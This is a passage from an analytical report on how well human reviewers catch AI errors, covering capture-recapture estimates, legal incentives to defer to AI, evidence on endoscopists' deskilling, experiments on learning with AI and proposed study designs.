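This gives 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain unseen. An expert should first confirm that all 36 are real, because false rejections would distort the result. The estimate is also uncertain with so few errors, and a total of 45 would fit the data reasonably well.

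The method assumes that A's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether B found it. This assumption is likely to fail when both reviewers see the same AI output. Suppose there are 100 errors. Forty look odd, and the AI presents the other 60 so convincingly that both reviewers accept them all. A finds 75% of the odd ones and B finds 60%, independently of each other.

| | 40 odd errors | 60 convincing errors | Total |
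|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Found by B | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Found by both | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Found by neither | 4 | 60 | 64 |

The reviewers' results are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives a total of 40 errors, with four unseen. There are actually 100 errors, and 64 are unseen. If A and B had found 30 and 24 of them independently, they would have had only about seven in common. Because both defer to the AI, they have 18 in common, which makes the estimate far too low. Adding a third reviewer who defers to the same AI would not solve the problem.

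It would help to have one person work from the source without seeing the AI's output. Suppose reviewer C does this and finds 60% of both kinds of error, or 60 errors in total. A also found 18 of these, so the estimate is 30 × 60 / 18 = 100. This works as long as C is equally likely to find the errors A caught and the errors A missed, even if C doesn't find every error. Errors that are hard for everyone to find would still make the estimate too low.

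The estimate can also be too high. If A checks mainly doses and B checks mainly dates, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. Both reviewers therefore need the same instructions and enough time to check everything.

### Legal risk and the decision to overrule

Reviewers in a laboratory rarely risk anything by disagreeing with an AI, but a doctor may face a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The researchers tested legal scenarios on mock juries, according to *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), an Axios newsletter that also describes a public assumption that AI is never wrong. Mock jurors decide invented cases, so the size of the effect in real courts is uncertain.

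Even a small legal risk could make doctors more deferential. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong, A the personal cost to the doctor of accepting a wrong answer, and O the personal cost of wrongly overruling a right one. A doctor who considers only these costs should overrule the AI when:

p > O / (O + A)

If wrongly overruling the AI and wrongly accepting its answer are equally bad, the doctor should overrule it whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it is three times as bad, the doctor should do so only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be wrong, and would therefore accept one that is 70% likely to be wrong. That doctor may have noticed the error and judged it correctly, so better training in spotting errors would not help.

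Protection from liability could have a similar effect. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients even though the physicians used them as intended. If such a law halved the penalty for accepting a wrong answer but left an equal penalty for overruling a correct one unchanged, the threshold for overruling would rise from 50% to 67%. A law that also protected doctors who overrule an AI for documented medical reasons would not have this effect if it reduced both penalties equally.

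To test whether reviewers miss errors or notice them and accept the answer anyway, investigators could ask reviewers to privately estimate the probability that the AI is wrong before the final decision. If reviewers often accept answers they consider probably wrong, they are responding to incentives or workplace rules, not failing to notice errors. An experiment could then randomly assign different penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly overruling the AI, and measure how much the catch rate changes.

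## Loss of skill and how it can be measured

A hospital can't assume that its reviewers' catch rate will stay the same from year to year. To catch an error, a reviewer usually needs the skill to get the case right alone, and long use of AI may weaken that skill. In the earlier example, reviewers gave right first answers on 80 of the AI's 100 wrong cases and kept 25 of them, or about 31%, after seeing the AI's answer. If their skill declined so that only 60 first answers were right, and they kept the same share, the catch rate would fall from 25% to 19% even though they were no more deferential to the AI.

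### Lost skill, skill never learned, and lower effort

A poor result from someone who works with AI can have at least three causes.

| Cause | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Loss of skill | The person does worse on an unaided test than on an equally hard one before using AI |
| Failure to acquire skill | A beginner who learns with AI does worse on an unaided test than similar beginners who learned without it |
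| Lower effort while the AI is on | The person searches less with the AI, but does as well as ever on an unaided test |

People who are used to working with an AI can also put in less effort when it is switched off. For example, a doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less carefully without them. Unaided results from ordinary work therefore reflect both skill and effort. A test that gives people a strong reason to do their best comes closer to measuring skill alone.

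Records of how people use AI can't replace a test taken without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records mostly show people using skills they already have and provide little evidence of whether they are acquiring new ones.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

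*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

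| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell at all four centres, and by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, but these adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful drop.

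### What else could explain the fall

The study has no reference standard, because nobody knows how many of the 1,443 patients examined without AI had adenomas. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because fewer patients had them.

Age and sex do not seem to explain the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so age alone would produce a 6-point drop only if the share of patients aged 60 or over fell by about 29 points. Judging by the medians, the actual shift was probably much smaller. The later group also contained more men, which should have raised detection by about half a point. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding barely changed the result.

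Patients' reasons for coming may also have changed, which is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been waiting may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The reason for referral was unknown for 35% of patients in the earlier period and 40% in the later one, so statistical adjustment cannot rule out this explanation.

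Doctors may also have hurried because they had more diagnostic work, although some of the increase presumably replaced the suspended screening work. Data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would help to show whether they did, but Budzyń and colleagues did not have these data.

The date determined whether the AI was on, so the result is less likely to be explained by doctors choosing which patients to examine without it. But this only helps when comparing AI-on and AI-off days in the later period. Patients in the winter may still have differed from those in the autumn.

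Detection on days with the AI on was also lower than before the AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients would lower detection whether the AI was on or off, and so would careless inspection, because the AI can only mark what the camera shows. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI over the same months, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

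The detection rate fell much more among the five female endoscopists (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%). It also fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against other changes over time as the cause by saying that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument counts equally against deskilling, meaning a loss of unaided skill. Their own explanation, that doctors become less motivated and less focused, describes lower effort. Lower effort would fit an eye-tracking experiment they cite, in which people moved their eyes less when they used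 AI to look for growths.

The study drew several published letters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also under the title *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may practise one task less and shift their attention to others, and that this is harmful only if they can no longer cope when the AI fails. In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say that trials must establish whether the effect is genuine. That description is fair, because the fall in detection is large enough to take seriously but the study can't show that AI caused it or that it lasts.

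### Results from Norway, Japan and the United States

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no clear loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

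| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The trial does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced group, the 95% interval for the odds of detection after AI was removed runs from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. AI did not improve this group's detection while it was in use, so these doctors may never have relied on it.

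The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. On average, their examinations after the AI's removal took place 17 months later than those before its introduction. Without a comparison group of similar trainees who never used AI, nobody can tell how much they would have improved without it. Some also did few examinations after the removal, and one did only 14.

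Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The trial could have tested this more directly by reporting detection separately for the first weeks after removal, since an average over several months could hide a short dip.

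*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre in Japan for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates and stayed about the same among the others. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and again there was no group that never used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring, but notes that the research team included developers of the system.

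The findings depend on which outcome is measured. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors in the Japanese study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Differences between the patients seem at least as plausible an explanation, since an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma. Such differences would also weaken the reassuring result on adenomas.

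The largest study could not measure unaided skill. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 randomly chosen US veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Detection rose by 4.2 points at the facilities with AI and fell by 0.7 at the others. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on doctors' skills remains undetermined.

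Together, these results make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists less likely than the Polish study alone would suggest. A smaller loss is still possible, as is one that appears only while doctors are using AI regularly.

### Experiments on learning with AI

Researchers can study failure to learn more easily than loss of skill, because they can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half were allowed to consult GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts.

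Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 4 to 30 points. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to catching an AI's errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not show whether the gap would last.

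Participants used the AI in different ways, and their scores varied accordingly.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
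| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

People chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations might have scored well anyway because they wanted to understand the library. To test whether asking for explanations protects learning, investigators would have to assign people at random to different ways of using the AI.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. Participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with optional AI help, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. But people who were struggling may have been the most likely to ask. Scores from the first round help account for differences in initial ability, but not for differences in how fast people learn.

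AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in supervised sessions, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and they still had an advantage a week later.

The results probably differ partly because the students needed to understand a topic, which an AI can explain, while the programmers needed working code, which it could write for them. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to study the code. A workplace that rewards speed may have the same effect on beginners.

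*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split in practice data from 10,419 competitive programmers. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams of two elite contests. Two programmers can therefore submit equally good work with AI even if only one of them is learning. The study was observational, so the elite programmers may have differed from the others in many other ways.

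None of these learning experiments involved medical trainees. The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway are the closest case, and the trial did not randomise them.

### Designs that could settle the question

Nobody knows how fast reviewers lose unaided skill, so the lengths below are estimates based on the existing studies.

| Design | What it can show | Shortest useful length |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled AI-off sessions | Whether unaided performance at work changes | Three months before AI and a year after |
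| Staggered introduction | Whether AI caused the change | About 18 months, to study a year of AI use |
| Randomised withdrawal | Whether the loss reverses, and how quickly | Six months after removal, following a year of use |
| Repeated matched tests | Whether people have lost skill or are making less effort | Before AI, then after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months |

**AI-off sessions.** Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, compare this with aviation, where pilots keep up their manual flying and EU rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. They also suggest unannounced breaks from AI.

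Unaided sessions provide little evidence of whether any one person has lost skill. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, investigators need about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each of the two periods they compare, even assuming that the results are independent. An endoscopist who did four a week would take almost four years to complete one period, while twenty endoscopists working at that rate would together take about ten weeks.

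Regular sessions also give people practice, so they may prevent the loss they are meant to measure. That is good for patients but makes the results a poor guide to hospitals where the AI is always on. A study could randomly assign some reviewers to weekly sessions and others to a short block every six months. Reviewers would also get regular practice if they decided before seeing the AI's answer, though they would know that help was coming.

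Researchers have to check that people really are working without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In a **staggered introduction**, sites receive the AI at different, randomly chosen times, and those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% at sites with the AI, and from 28% to 25% over the same months at sites still waiting. The estimated effect of the AI is then a fall of 3 percentage points, because detection also fell by 3 points without it.

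The US veterans' study had much of this structure, but MedPath, a trial registry, lists its outcome as detection at the start and after six months, and the study did not include sessions with the AI off. Adding them at the 42 facilities would have made it possible to test skill loss directly. The longest wait limits how much AI use such a study can cover, so studying a full year of use requires some sites to wait at least a year after the first ones start. With three months of baseline measurements and three months of final ones, the study would take about 18 months.

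In a randomised withdrawal study, investigators remove the AI from a random half of the reviewers after a year or more of use, then measure their unaided performance weekly at first and monthly after that. Recovery within days would suggest that reviewers had been making little effort, while recovery over several months would suggest that they were relearning the skill. The other half keep the AI and take occasional unaided tests, which show whether the withdrawal caused the recovery. Investigators also need results from before the AI was introduced, because without them a stable score could mean either no loss or a lasting one.

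**Repeated matched tests.** In each test, reviewers work without AI on a new set of cases that have a known reference standard. Fixed sets of recorded examinations or documents avoid the problem of changing patients that affected the Polish study. The sets must be equally hard, so investigators should give them to different reviewers in different orders. If people who never use AI score 70% on one set and 64% on the next, an AI user with the same two scores has not lost skill.

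These tests are most useful alongside AI-off sessions. Suppose reviewers' unaided accuracy at work falls from 80% to 70% over a year. If their scores on the matched tests stay at 80%, they still have the skill but are using less of it. If those scores also fall to 70%, the reviewers have probably lost some of the skill.

Beginners need a different comparison because they have no earlier skill to lose. Ong and colleagues suggest that trainees should perhaps not use AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. A training programme could test this by randomly assigning trainees to use AI either from the start or only after they qualify for independent work. The trial would have to last that whole stage of training, often a year or two, and end with one test without AI and one with planted AI errors.

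### When the unaided baseline has already changed

Budzyń and colleagues point out that deskilling could distort randomised trials of AI. In the Polish data, detection after AI was introduced was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, a gain of 2.9 points. But 25.3% is 3.1 points lower than the detection rate before AI was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the patients may have changed, but the example shows how AI could appear helpful because it had made doctors worse at working without it.

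The right baseline depends on what a hospital wants to know. To find out what would happen if its AI failed tomorrow, it should compare aided work with how its staff perform unaided today. A hospital that is deciding whether to introduce AI needs to know how staff perform before they have used it.

Loss of skill is harder to deal with in a crossover study than memory of the cases or ordinary carry-over. It also makes deference look smaller. In the example at the start of this section, the measured wrong-advice effect shrinks from −55 points (25 − 80) to −41 (19 − 60). A company could present this as progress, although the reviewers catch fewer errors than before. The smaller effect would also make a non-inferiority test easier to pass.

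A longer washout may not restore lost skill. It gives readers more time to forget the cases, but they may regain a skill only by practising it, and those who return to a hospital where the AI is always on will use it during the washout. Having everyone read unaided first protects the baseline from AI used in the study, but not from years of AI use at work.

Investigators can test whether a washout is long enough by randomly assigning readers to one, three or six months of work without AI before the unaided reading. If scores are still rising at six months, the shorter periods were inadequate. If scores are level across the three groups, the readers may have recovered fully or may have lost some skill permanently, and investigators need a baseline from before the readers used AI to tell which. Hospitals that have not yet introduced AI can record one now by having their staff read a fixed set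 of cases. People who learned their work with AI have no such baseline, so investigators would have to compare them with people who trained without it.
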